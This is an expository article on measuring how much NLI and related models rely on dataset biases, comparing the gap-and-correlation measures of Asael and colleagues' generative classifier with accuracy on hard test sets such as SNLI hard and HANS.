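# Measuring how much a trained model still relies on a known dataset bias

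## Dataset bias, bias-only models and hard test sets

A dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the correct label but is not part of the task. In a well-known case involving negation words, some widely used datasets of sentence pairs have a bias where a second sentence containing "nobody" or "never" tends to contradict the first, so a model can often get the label right by spotting the word. Models readily learn such regularities because training rewards a correct label however the model arrives at it. The standard test does little to expose the problem, since its examples normally come from the same source as the training data and carry the same bias. A model's reliance on a bias is the degree to which its output depends on the biased feature. Researchers have devised training methods, known as debiasing, to reduce this reliance, but measuring how much remains afterwards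 is a separate problem.

### Natural language inference and its two main datasets

Much of this research concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it may or may not be true.

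In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these sentences to instruct the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The corpus holds 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels. Four more workers judged each test pair, and a pair has a final label only if at least three of the five people, including the writer, agreed on it. This leaves 9,824 of the 10,000 test pairs.

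Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed much the same procedure with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. The training set covers only five of the genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

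Going by the published totals, the average SNLI worker wrote about 230 sentences, and people who write that many captions for pay fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes these habits. Entailed hypotheses often use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", since replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to keep a sentence true. Neutral ones often add a purpose or a cause. Contradictions often contain negations, but also "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60 percent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. The example in the workers' instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and Gururangan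 and colleagues think it likely that this example primed the workers. They inferred this from the word lists and did not test other instructions.

A simple statistic for a word *w* and label *l* is p(*l*|*w*), the share of hypotheses containing *w* that have label *l*. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used it to look for "give-away" words. With three balanced labels, it is near one third for each label if the word is uninformative. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(*l*|*w*)/p(*l*), which is zero for an uninformative word and positive for a cue for the label. The bias is spread over many words, and even the five most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI each occur in only 0.1 to 3.2 percent of contradictions.

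The bias is in the distribution of the data, where "outdoors" appears with one label far more often than with the others. This doesn't make any individual example wrong. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the premise, and knowing that a dog is an animal is part of the task.

### Predicting the label from part of the input

A bias-only model receives only the biased part of the input. In the running example, a hypothesis-only model gets "The pets are sitting on a couch" and has to choose a label without seeing the premise about dogs in a field. If this model does better than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses alone carry information about the label.

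Hypotheses alone carry a lot of information about the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and adjacent word pairs, on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It reached 67.0 percent on the test set, where always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline) gives 34.3. On MNLI it scored 53.9 percent (matched) and 52.3 (mismatched), against a baseline of about 35. In concurrent work, Poliak and colleagues got 69.0 percent on SNLI and about 55 on MNLI with a recurrent neural network. They tried ten NLI datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. Their network did no better than the baseline on SICK, whose sentences were generated by applying rewriting rules rather than invented by people.

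These accuracies depend on the classifier as well as on the data. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2022), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone and got 70.8 percent on SNLI and 59.8 percent on MNLI. A bias-only accuracy is best read as a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses, since a stronger model may do better. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also reach high accuracy on NLI data written by language models, and that a classifier trained on one language model's sentences transfers better to another model's sentences than to SNLI.

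Other biases, such as word overlap, need their own bias-only models. Word overlap also comes from annotators' working habits, since deleting words from the old caption is a quick way to write a true one. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of other hypotheses. To isolate this cue, Asael and colleagues masked every word that the premise and hypothesis do not share. In the couch example, only "are" and "a" remain. A classifier trained on the remaining words scored 56.3 percent on MNLI's mismatched development set, where the most common label makes up 35.2 percent of examples.

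In visual question answering, a system answers a question about an image, and the question is the biased part of the input. *VQA* (2015) describes three baselines that never use the image. One picks at random from the 1,000 most common answers. Another always answers "yes", the most popular answer overall. The third classifies the question by its opening words and gives the most popular answer for that type, such as "tennis" for "what sport". In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) measured the accuracy of this question-type rule at 32.1 percent on the second version of the dataset, and that of a network that reads the whole question at 43.0 percent. They then redivided the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. On this split, VQA-CP, the same two predictors fell to 8.8 and 16.0 percent. The rule should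 in principle have dropped to zero, and the remainder comes from disagreement among the people who supplied the answers.

### The easy and hard sets

Gururangan and colleagues also used their hypothesis-only classifier to split each test set into an easy set of examples it labels correctly and a hard set of examples it gets wrong. If the classifier correctly labels "The pets are sitting on a couch" a contradiction, that pair goes in the easy set. An entailed pair with "sleeping" in the hypothesis will probably go in the hard set.

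The Stanford NLP Group distributes the hard subset on the dataset's official page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*. In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) matched SNLI with the original photographs and reported 3,261 hard examples among the 9,824 test pairs. The hard examples comprise 1,058 entailments, 1,135 contradictions and 1,068 neutral pairs. The hard set is therefore 33.2 percent of the test set, leaving 6,563 easy pairs, which is consistent with a classifier that is about 67 percent accurate.

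Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three of the strongest NLI models at the time on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part. DAM aligns the words of the two sentences, ignoring word order, while ESIM and DIIN are more elaborate neural networks. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | SNLI full | SNLI hard | SNLI easy | MNLI matched full | MNLI matched hard | MNLI matched easy |
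|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

The full score is the average of the scores on the easy and hard subsets, weighted by subset size. For DIIN on SNLI, 0.668 × 93.4 + 0.332 × 72.7 is 86.5, which matches its full score.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The drops in accuracy from easy to hard pairs, which range from 20.7 to 29.5 points in the table, fit that conclusion. Still, DIIN gets 72.7 percent right on pairs where the fastText classifier scores zero by construction, so it must be using more than that classifier's cues. Hard pairs could also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cues, in which case part of the drop does not reflect reliance on them. The accuracies in the table have since been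 surpassed. In 2022 Asael and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pre-trained model with 11 billion parameters, and reported 92.8 percent on the full SNLI test set and 85.0 percent on the hard set.

The hard set still contains cues, and it is specific to the classifier that defined it. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a cue against contradiction. The hypothesis-only BERT model of Asael and colleagues still gets 32.1 percent on the SNLI hard set, because it has learned cues that fastText missed. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses a list of word patterns associated with particular labels instead of a classifier, and counts a pair as hard only if every such pattern in the hypothesis is associated with a wrong label. This strict rule leaves only about 370 pairs from MNLI's mismatched development set, according to the survey of test sets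 in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020).

### Challenge sets and other datasets

A filtered hard subset consists of ordinary test examples, but one can also write new examples on which the cue fails. The best-known set of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built to test reliance on word overlap (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019). They generated 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The hypothesis always uses only words from the premise, but the premise entails it in exactly half of the pairs. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap is therefore right on 50 percent of the pairs.

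McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support that rule and 261 that go against it, so training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt it. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84 percent on the MNLI test. On HANS, it was right in 95 to 99 percent of the cases where entailment was the correct answer and in 4 to 16 percent of the others, depending on the kind of overlap. The average over all of HANS, calculated from the published scores, is about 55 percent. This pattern is hard to explain without the overlap rule, and the balanced labels make it visible. However, a low score on HANS can also partly reflect unfamiliar input. MNLI pairs often run to 20 or 30 tokens with one or two in common, as Asael and colleagues point out, whereas HANS pairs share nearly every token.

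The remaining option is to test on a different dataset for the same task. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scores 86.7 percent on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 60.7 percent after training on MNLI. That drop reflects every difference between photo captions and the five genres in MNLI's training portion, so it is weak evidence about any one bias. Workers also wrote the hypotheses of both corpora to similar instructions, so some cues may well carry over. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) therefore trains on SNLI or MNLI and tests on SICK and JOCI, for which people judged ready-made pairs instead of writing hypotheses. Its experiments suggest that the cues still have some influence on results for these test sets, but less.

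HANS and the borrowed datasets are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, meaning their examples come from a different distribution than the training data. Many researchers also count hard subsets as OOD because the filtering changes the mix of examples.

### Training against a bias-only model

A bias-only model can also be used in training, to make the examples it already solves count for less. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train the bias-only model and freeze it, then train the main model in an ensemble with it. For each example they multiply the two models' probabilities label by label, rescale the products to sum to one, compute the loss on the result and update only the main model, which is used alone at test time. Suppose the bias-only model gives "The pets are sitting on a couch" a probability of 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for each other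 label, while the untrained main model gives one third to each. The ensemble then gives contradiction 0.90. If contradiction is correct, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the example changes the main model little. If one of the other labels is correct, the loss is 3.00. A simpler variant weights each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label, which is 0.10 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

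This removes much of the incentive to learn the cue, but the cue is still in the data and the main model can still use it. After debiasing, the model should still label the couch sentence a contradiction. It may do so because running dogs are not sitting or because it associates couches with contradictions. The label is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the model still relies on the cue. Accuracy on the hard set isn't enough to show this either, since a model can do well there and still do much better on the full test set. Asael and colleagues therefore look at the gap between those two accuracies and at the model's correlation with a bias-only model.

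## The case that a small gap and a low correlation show an unbiased model

Asael and colleagues call a model unbiased when the gap and the correlation are both close to zero. They also built a classifier that should be unbiased for a mathematical reason, so they can test the two measures on it.

### Structural bias

The proposal starts by splitting the input *X* into the biased features *B* and the remainder *R* = *X* − *B*. A dataset has a structural bias if a model can learn to predict the label *y* reliably from *B* alone. This is a problem only when the task should make such a prediction impossible. In NLI, it is a problem if *B* is the hypothesis and *R* the premise, because whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise. For the word-overlap bias, *B* is the set of words the two sentences share. Asael and colleagues add that *B* could be a person's race or gender in a dataset about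 individuals.

To use this definition, a researcher has to know which part of the input contains the bias, but not what the bias consists of, so they don't need to list give-away words such as "nobody" and "sleeping". The definition doesn't cover a bias in a part of the input that no one suspects.

A model still has to read *B*, since the hypothesis is half of the input. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) attribute the problem to the relation between the features and the label, which may not hold outside the dataset, rather than to the features themselves. An unbiased model in this sense uses the hypothesis together with the premise, but does not favor a label based on the hypothesis alone.

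### The argument for each measure

Suppose one model scores 90 percent on the full test set and 80 on the hard set, and another scores 70 on both. The first is more accurate on the hard set, but it does much better when the cue helps, so Asael and colleagues conclude that it must retain some of the bias, while the second probably retains none. They say the first model is good enough for some applications, but for others it is critical to remove the bias completely.

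Their first measure is therefore the gap:

Δ = accuracy on the full test set − accuracy on the hard set

An unbiased model cannot exploit *B*, even where *B* points to the right label. It should therefore do about as well on the full set as on the hard set, and Asael and colleagues infer that a low Δ indicates an unbiased model. This inference reverses the original argument, which shows only that an unbiased model should have a small gap. It is safe only if nothing else makes gaps small and if hard pairs are no harder than other pairs once *B* is set aside.

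The second measure, ρ, is the correlation between the tested model's predictions and those of a bias-only model. A model that consistently makes the same decisions as one that has seen only *B* is probably using *B* in the same way, so a high ρ is further evidence that bias remains. Asael and colleagues give no formula, but their values are consistent with a correlation between the two models' right-or-wrong outcomes, which is algebraically related to Δ. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses similar reasoning when it counts a drop from 49.85 to 45.00 percent in agreement with a hypothesis-only model as substantial debiasing.

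### A classifier with a uniform prior

A standard NLI model is discriminative, meaning that it estimates the probability of each label directly from the whole input. Asael and colleagues instead train a generative classifier, which estimates how probable the remainder is given the biased part and a label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(*y* | *B*, *R*) = p(*R* | *y*, *B*) p(*y* | *B*) / Σ p(*R* | *y*′, *B*) p(*y*′ | *B*)

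The denominator sums over the three labels *y*′. The first factor in the numerator is the likelihood of the premise. The second is the prior, the probability of the label given only the hypothesis, which is what a hypothesis-only model estimates. Because the two factors are separate, one can replace the learned prior with a probability of one third for each label.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is "The pets are sitting on a couch", the premise is "A cat and a dog are sitting on a sofa", and the likelihoods of this premise under entailment, neutral and contradiction are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. With a uniform prior, entailment gets a probability of 0.60 and the classifier answers correctly. If the prior instead comes from a hypothesis-only model that gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, multiplying the likelihood ratios by the prior gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.90. Contradiction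 then gets 0.90/1.35, or 0.67, and the classifier is wrong.

The likelihood comes from a pretrained language model. Asael and colleagues put a token for the label in front of the hypothesis and fine-tune the model to produce the premise word by word. At test time they try all three label tokens and choose the one that makes the actual premise most probable. For the overlap bias, the model receives the label and the pair with all unshared words masked, and has to restore the full text. They use BERT and BART. BART suits this task because it was pretrained to reconstruct damaged text.

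Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* that hypothesis-only cues cannot bias a model that predicts the premise. Because a premise can be any sentence, they considered this objective too hard to estimate and approximated it with discriminative classifiers.

Whether a uniform prior removes the cue depends on the direction of generation. The classifier in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) also has a uniform prior, but it generates the hypothesis from the premise and the label. Such a model can learn that "nobody" is a likely word in a contradiction. The cue is then part of the likelihood, so a uniform prior does not remove it.

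### What the proof establishes

Asael and colleagues call their classifier provably unbiased. The proof concerns its ability to predict the label from *B* alone, which they define as its average answer over all possible remainders:

p(*y* | *B*) = Σ p(*y* | *R*, *B*) p(*R* | *B*)

The sum runs over *R*. By Bayes' rule, each term equals p(*R* | *y*, *B*) p(*y* | *B*). The second factor doesn't depend on *R*, so it can move outside the sum. The first is a probability distribution over remainders, so it sums to 1. The average answer therefore equals the prior, and with a uniform prior it is one third for every label, whatever the hypothesis.

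This is exact, and it holds regardless of how well the model has learned its task. But the weights p(*R* | *B*) are the model's own distribution over premises, not the distribution in the data. Sampling from the model's distribution with a uniform prior means picking a label at random and having the model write a premise to go with it. Real datasets don't pair premises and hypotheses this way, which limits the proof in two ways.

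The classifier's predictions on real data still vary with the hypothesis. Suppose there are only two labels, and 90 percent of the pairs with a hypothesis about sleeping are contradictions. The premise describes someone active in 90 percent of the contradictions and 10 percent of the other pairs, and the model has learned these likelihoods perfectly. With a uniform prior, it gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 when the premise describes someone active and 0.10 otherwise. If the model generated premises under this prior, half would describe someone active, and the average probability of contradiction would be 0.50, as the proof requires. In the data, 82 percent of the premises describe someone active, so the average is 0.76. For a hypothesis with 10 percent contradictions and the same likelihoods, the average would be 0.24.

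Nothing is wrong with this model. A perfect model's answers would vary even more with the hypothesis: it would answer "contradiction" 90 percent of the time in one case and 10 percent in the other. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point about protected attributes: if the true label depends on a feature, so does the output of a perfect predictor. Independence from *B* on biased data is therefore not a sensible definition of an unbiased model, and the proof doesn't establish it.

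The other limitation is more damaging, because a classifier can satisfy the proof and still base its answer on the hypothesis alone for every real example. Suppose that, given some hypothesis, the model assigns every real premise twice as much probability under contradiction as under either other label. Real premises get a total probability of 0.8 under contradiction and 0.4 under each of the others, and the rest goes to strings that no one would write. With a uniform prior, the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.8/1.6, or 0.50, on every real premise, so it always answers "contradiction" on real examples. On the strings that no one would write, it gives contradiction an average probability of only 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by the model's own distribution, is exactly one third.

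Training the likelihood on real premises discourages the model from assigning probability to nonsense, because doing so raises the loss. But then whether the classifier is unbiased on real data depends on how well this training works, which has to be tested.

### The experiment with an artificial cue

When researchers plant a cue, they know exactly where the bias is and how strong it is. He et al. added a label name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. In training, the label was correct at a set "cheating rate" and random otherwise, while in the test it was always random. Standard models still performed well with a mild bias but lost about 20 points of accuracy at a rate of 0.9. At a rate of 1, every model's accuracy falls to chance, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the cue from the real task.

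Asael and colleagues adapted this design to MNLI by putting a token in front of each hypothesis. With probability *p* the token matches the true label, and otherwise it is drawn at random from the three label tokens. A random token is right a third of the time, so at *p* = 0.9 the token is correct in 93 percent of examples. They trained a standard and a generative BERT model at values of *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, and tested both on hard MNLI examples without the artificial bias. The standard model's accuracy fell steadily as *p* rose and eventually dropped below the generative model's, which barely changed.

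The gap Δ here is the difference between accuracy on the development set with tokens as in training and accuracy on the same set with random tokens, so it does not use a hard subset. The bias-only model for ρ answers with the label that the token stands for. Both Δ and ρ rose quickly with *p* for the standard model and stayed near zero for the generative one. For ρ, this was true whether the test tokens were random or as biased as in training.

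Part of the rise in Δ would occur even if the model's reliance on the token stayed constant. If a model copies the token on a share *s* of examples and ignores it on the rest, its gap is *s* × 2*p*/3. A model that copies the token 30 percent of the time would therefore have a gap of 6 points at *p* = 0.3 and 18 points at *p* = 0.9. The correlation on random tokens avoids this problem because those tokens carry no information about the label. It is therefore better evidence that the standard model's reliance grows.

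This case is also about as favourable to the generative classifier as any could be. Once the label is known, the token provides no further information about the premise, so a well-trained model can ignore it when computing the premise's likelihood. The model cannot ignore a word like "sleeping", because the word is part of the hypothesis's meaning as well as a cue.

### Results on the biases in SNLI and MNLI

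For the hypothesis-only bias, Asael and colleagues used the published hard sets of SNLI and MNLI. These are the results for BART, with accuracies in percent and averaged over three runs. For MNLI, the correlations come from the mismatched development set and the accuracies from the matched test sets.

| Model | SNLI full | SNLI hard | Δ | ρ | MNLI full | MNLI hard | Δ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
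| Hypothesis-only | 70.37 | 31.61 | 38.76 | – | 57.89 | 37.83 | 20.05 | – |
| Standard | 90.78 | 81.04 | 9.74 | 0.271 | 85.67 | 78.84 | 6.83 | 0.223 |
| Generative, hypothesis-only prior | 84.36 | 67.22 | 17.14 | – | 73.85 | 60.79 | 13.06 | – |
| Generative, uniform prior | 70.80 | 73.16 | −2.36 | −0.025 | 64.22 | 64.11 | 0.11 | −0.009 |
| Generative, fine-tuned | 86.30 | 82.20 | 4.09 | 0.09 | 79.66 | 76.45 | 3.21 | 0.07 |

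The best evidence for Δ as a measure comes from comparing the two priors. Generative training does not use the prior, so one can switch this bias on and off at test time. Switching it on raises accuracy on the full SNLI test set by 13.6 points, lowers accuracy on the hard set by 5.9 points, and moves the gap from −2.36 to 17.14. MNLI shows the same pattern. Δ therefore responds strongly when someone adds a known preference based on the hypothesis and changes nothing else.

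Asael and colleagues provide two reference points for ρ. A model that always gives the most common label has a correlation of 0.005 on SNLI and 0.055 on MNLI, and one that answers at random has −0.018 and −0.006. The generative classifier's values are about as close to zero as these.

They have no such reference for Δ, and it is unclear how low it must be to show that a model is unbiased. They describe gaps between −2 and 3 points as low, and they count the generative version of BERT as unbiased with a gap of 2.26 on MNLI (standard deviation 0.5 over the runs). Yet they list an earlier debiasing method's gap of 3.00 among the large gaps of prior work. The other debiased models on that list have gaps of 5.69 to 9.47 points, so the generative models do have smaller gaps than most of them. BART's gap of −2.36 on SNLI raises a different question, because it means the model does better on hard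 pairs than on the full set, which ignoring the hypothesis-only cue should not cause.

To test for overlap bias, Asael and colleagues built a hard set from the MNLI examples that an overlap-only model gets wrong. The standard BART model scores 86.44 percent on the full mismatched development set and 79.72 percent on its hard examples, with a gap (Δ) of 6.73 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.171. The generative model scores 63.67 and 65.56 percent, with a Δ of −1.88 and a ρ of −0.043. On the three parts of HANS, the generative model scores 50.7, 57.7 and 53.2 percent, not much better than guessing. Asael and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar input, since HANS pairs contain almost none of the masks that the model saw in training. That may well be right, but it means that the HANS results can't confirm that the model is unbiased, as Δ and ρ suggest.

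### Why the generative model is weak, and a hybrid

The generative classifier scores 20 points lower than the standard model on the full SNLI test set. Some loss is expected because the model gives up a useful cue, but Asael and colleagues think the main cause is the training task. To predict a premise, a model has to learn what photo captions are like in general, including details such as the colour of people's shirts, and little of this is relevant to the label. When annotators highlighted the words that explain each label in a version of SNLI, they marked less than 21 percent of the words in a premise on average.

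The premises the model generates are correspondingly poor. For "the woman is young", with neutral as the label, it generated a premise about a woman in a red shirt sitting on a bench with a bag in her lap. For "the woman has been shot", it generated nearly the same sentence under both neutral and contradiction, with only the shirt changing between blue and black. If the label hardly changes the likelihoods the model assigns to premises, those likelihoods can't do much to identify the label.

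Their remedy is a second round of training. They compute label probabilities by Bayes' rule, using a frozen hypothesis-only model as the prior, and adjust the likelihood to make the correct label more probable. At test time they replace the prior with a uniform one. This is close to the ensemble of Clark and colleagues, since in both methods a frozen model accounts for the labels that can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and the part kept at test time accounts for the rest.

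The hybrid is the most attractive model in the table. On SNLI, its gap is less than half the standard model's, its correlation is a third, and its hard-set accuracy is slightly higher. It loses 4.5 points on the full test set, all on easy pairs, where its accuracy is about 88.3 percent compared with the standard model's 95.6 (calculated from the published scores and the size of the hard set). On MNLI, it scores 2.4 points below the standard model on the hard set. For the overlap bias, it scores 79.87 on the full set and 74.98 on the hard part, with Δ at 4.89 and ρ at 0.106, so there too its lower Δ and ρ come with lower hard-set accuracy.

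Asael and colleagues also tried the second round with a uniform prior throughout. That model scores 90.32 percent on the SNLI development set and 77.17 on its hard part, a gap of 13.15 points, compared with 11.90 for the standard model on the same data. The proof still covers this model, because it has a probability distribution over premises and a uniform prior, so its average prediction over its own premises is exactly one third for each label. Rewarding correct labels has evidently moved the cue into the likelihood, much as in the example with the strings that no one writes. A classifier can therefore be "provably unbiased" and have a larger gap than an ordinary one. Either the proof does not guarantee an unbiased model on real data, or Δ is misleading here.

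### Fewer correct answers on the hard set

The results are similar with larger models. With the 11-billion-parameter T5, the generative classifier scores 76.76 percent on the full SNLI test set and 78.53 on the hard set, a gap of −1.77. The standard version has a larger gap, 7.80, but scores higher on the hard set, at 85.00. Asael and colleagues also tried prompt-tuning, which leaves the model frozen and trains only a few extra input tokens. With prompt-tuning, the generative classifier scored 79.91 on the full set and 79.70 on the hard set, a gap of 0.21, while the standard model scored 92.88 and 85.46. The prompt-tuned hybrid nearly matched the standard model on the hard set, at 85.22, with a gap of 4.46.

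Without the second round of training, the generative classifier scores below the standard model on every hard set, by 7.9 points on SNLI with BART, 14.7 on MNLI and 14.2 for the overlap bias. Belinkov and colleagues' two methods, forerunners of this approach, also scored below their baseline on the SNLI hard set, by 1.75 and 12.42 points.

Generative classifiers don't always have this weakness. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared them with standard classifiers on four image datasets and one of online comments, and found that they did better on all five when the test data differed from the training data. On the group of comments where each classifier did worst, the generative one was right 61.4 percent of the time and the standard one 53.3 percent. The generative classifier's overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8 percent against 90.6, but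 its smaller gap came with better results on the difficult cases. However, Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, whereas the standard models of Asael and colleagues had the benefit of pretraining.

The two criteria give conflicting results on SNLI. Based on the published accuracies, the standard BART model, which Asael and colleagues call biased, labels about 2,643 of the 3,261 hard pairs correctly. The generative model, which they call unbiased, labels about 2,386 correctly, or about 257 fewer.

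## The case for judging a model by its accuracy on hard tests

Most debiasing papers report accuracy on a hard test, where the cue fails, usually alongside accuracy on the standard test. They count higher accuracy on the hard test as success. By this criterion, the standard BART model is better than the generative classifier.

The argument for judging a model by its accuracy on hard tests is that people use a model for its answers. Suppose a newspaper uses an NLI model to check whether an article supports each sentence of the article's summary. Some of these sentences contain "never", and the newspaper needs the model to answer "entailment" when the article supports them. Accuracy on hard examples estimates how often it will, which the gap and the correlation don't do. A model can close the gap just by getting worse on easy examples.

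### Closing the gap by losing easy examples

This happened in an experiment in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, by Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020). They trained InferSent, a recurrent network older than BERT, on SNLI in three ways: ordinary training, a product of experts, and debiased focal loss. The product of experts is the ensemble of Clark and colleagues, but with both models trained at the same time. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *b*)², where *b* is the probability that the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label. For the couch hypothesis, *b* is 0.90, so the pair gets a weight of 0.01 and has almost no effect on training.

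| Training of InferSent | SNLI full | SNLI hard | Gap (Δ), calculated | SNLI easy, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.24 | 68.91 | 15.33 | 91.9 |
| Product of experts | 80.35 | 73.69 | 6.66 | 83.7 |
| Debiased focal loss | 73.54 | 73.05 | 0.49 | 73.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and the size of the hard set. Debiased focal loss clearly has the smallest gap, but it does slightly worse than the product of experts on hard pairs. Its gap is smaller only because it gets about 650 more easy pairs wrong.

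*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports a similar case with BERT on MNLI. The product of experts scored 82.8 percent on the matched test set and 79.8 percent on its hard subset. The learned mixin, a variant by Clark and colleagues in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, scored 79.5 and 79.2 percent. The gaps are therefore 3.0 and 0.3 points, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the one that is less accurate on both tests.

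Advocates of the gap can correctly point out that an unbiased model should lose accuracy on easy examples, because it no longer uses a cue that helps there. The InferSent model with a gap of 0.49 may well be the least biased of the three, but it is still hard to see why the newspaper should prefer it.

### What the main methods achieved

The table shows some of the best-known results. Each arrow points from the score after ordinary training to the score after debiasing. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The others are accuracies in percent.

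| Source | Task and model | Standard test | Test where the cue fails | Score on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | NLI, BERT | 84.24 → 83.54 | HANS | 62.40 → 69.19 |
| Clark and colleagues | Question answering, BiDAF | 80.61 → 75.94 | Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 → 51.84 |
| Clark and colleagues | Visual question answering | – | VQA-CP | 39.18 → 52.05 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | NLI, BERT | 90.53 → 89.57 | SNLI hard | 80.53 → 83.01 |
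| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Fact checking, BERT | 85.99 → 86.46 | FEVER Symmetric | 56.49 → 66.25 |
| Utama and colleagues | NLI, BERT | 84.3 → 84.3 | HANS | 61.1 → 69.1 |

Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In FEVER Symmetric, every claim appears with each label, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess.

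These are substantial gains, and some carry over to other data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets that share the biases of SNLI and MNLI to a lesser extent. Both of their methods beat ordinary training on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, although they tuned the strength of the debiasing on validation data from each target dataset. The debiased models' losses also correlated less with those of the bias-only model, which agrees with the results on the hard tests.

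Clark and colleagues got their Adversarial SQuAD and VQA-CP figures from a learned mixin with an added penalty, which stops the main model from ignoring the bias-only model. They had no suitable validation data, so they chose the penalty's strength by scores on the tests themselves. Without the penalty, the learned mixin reached 48.69 percent on VQA-CP and did no better than ordinary training on Adversarial SQuAD.

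Giving little weight to the examples that the bias-only model solves lowers accuracy on standard tests because it in effect makes the training set smaller. Utama and colleagues avoid this with confidence regularization. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher. They then raise each of its probabilities to the power 1 − *b*, rescale them to sum to one, and train a new model to reproduce the result. If the teacher gives "contradiction" 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, and *b* is 0.90, the new targets are about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If *b* is 0.05, they stay close to the original, at 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06. The new model still learns that the couch pair is a contradiction, but with less confidence. This is how it can gain 8 points on HANS with no loss on MNLI.

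The method did less well on paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), is so biased that word overlap alone is enough to label almost 80 percent of the examples correctly. PAWS is a challenge set of question pairs with nearly the same words, most of which differ in meaning. Ordinary BERT got 96.9 percent of the paraphrases in PAWS right and 9.8 percent of the non-paraphrases. With the product of experts, these figures became 71.0 and 49.9, and with confidence regularization 91.0 and 19.8. To a large extent, the debiased models just predict "paraphrase" less often. A single score on a test where most examples have the same label would not show this.

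Recent models that read both images and text show a similar pattern. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with misleading cues. As the share of misleading examples rose, both models got better at handling kinds of misleading cues they hadn't seen, but worse on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that the models may have picked up new shortcuts.

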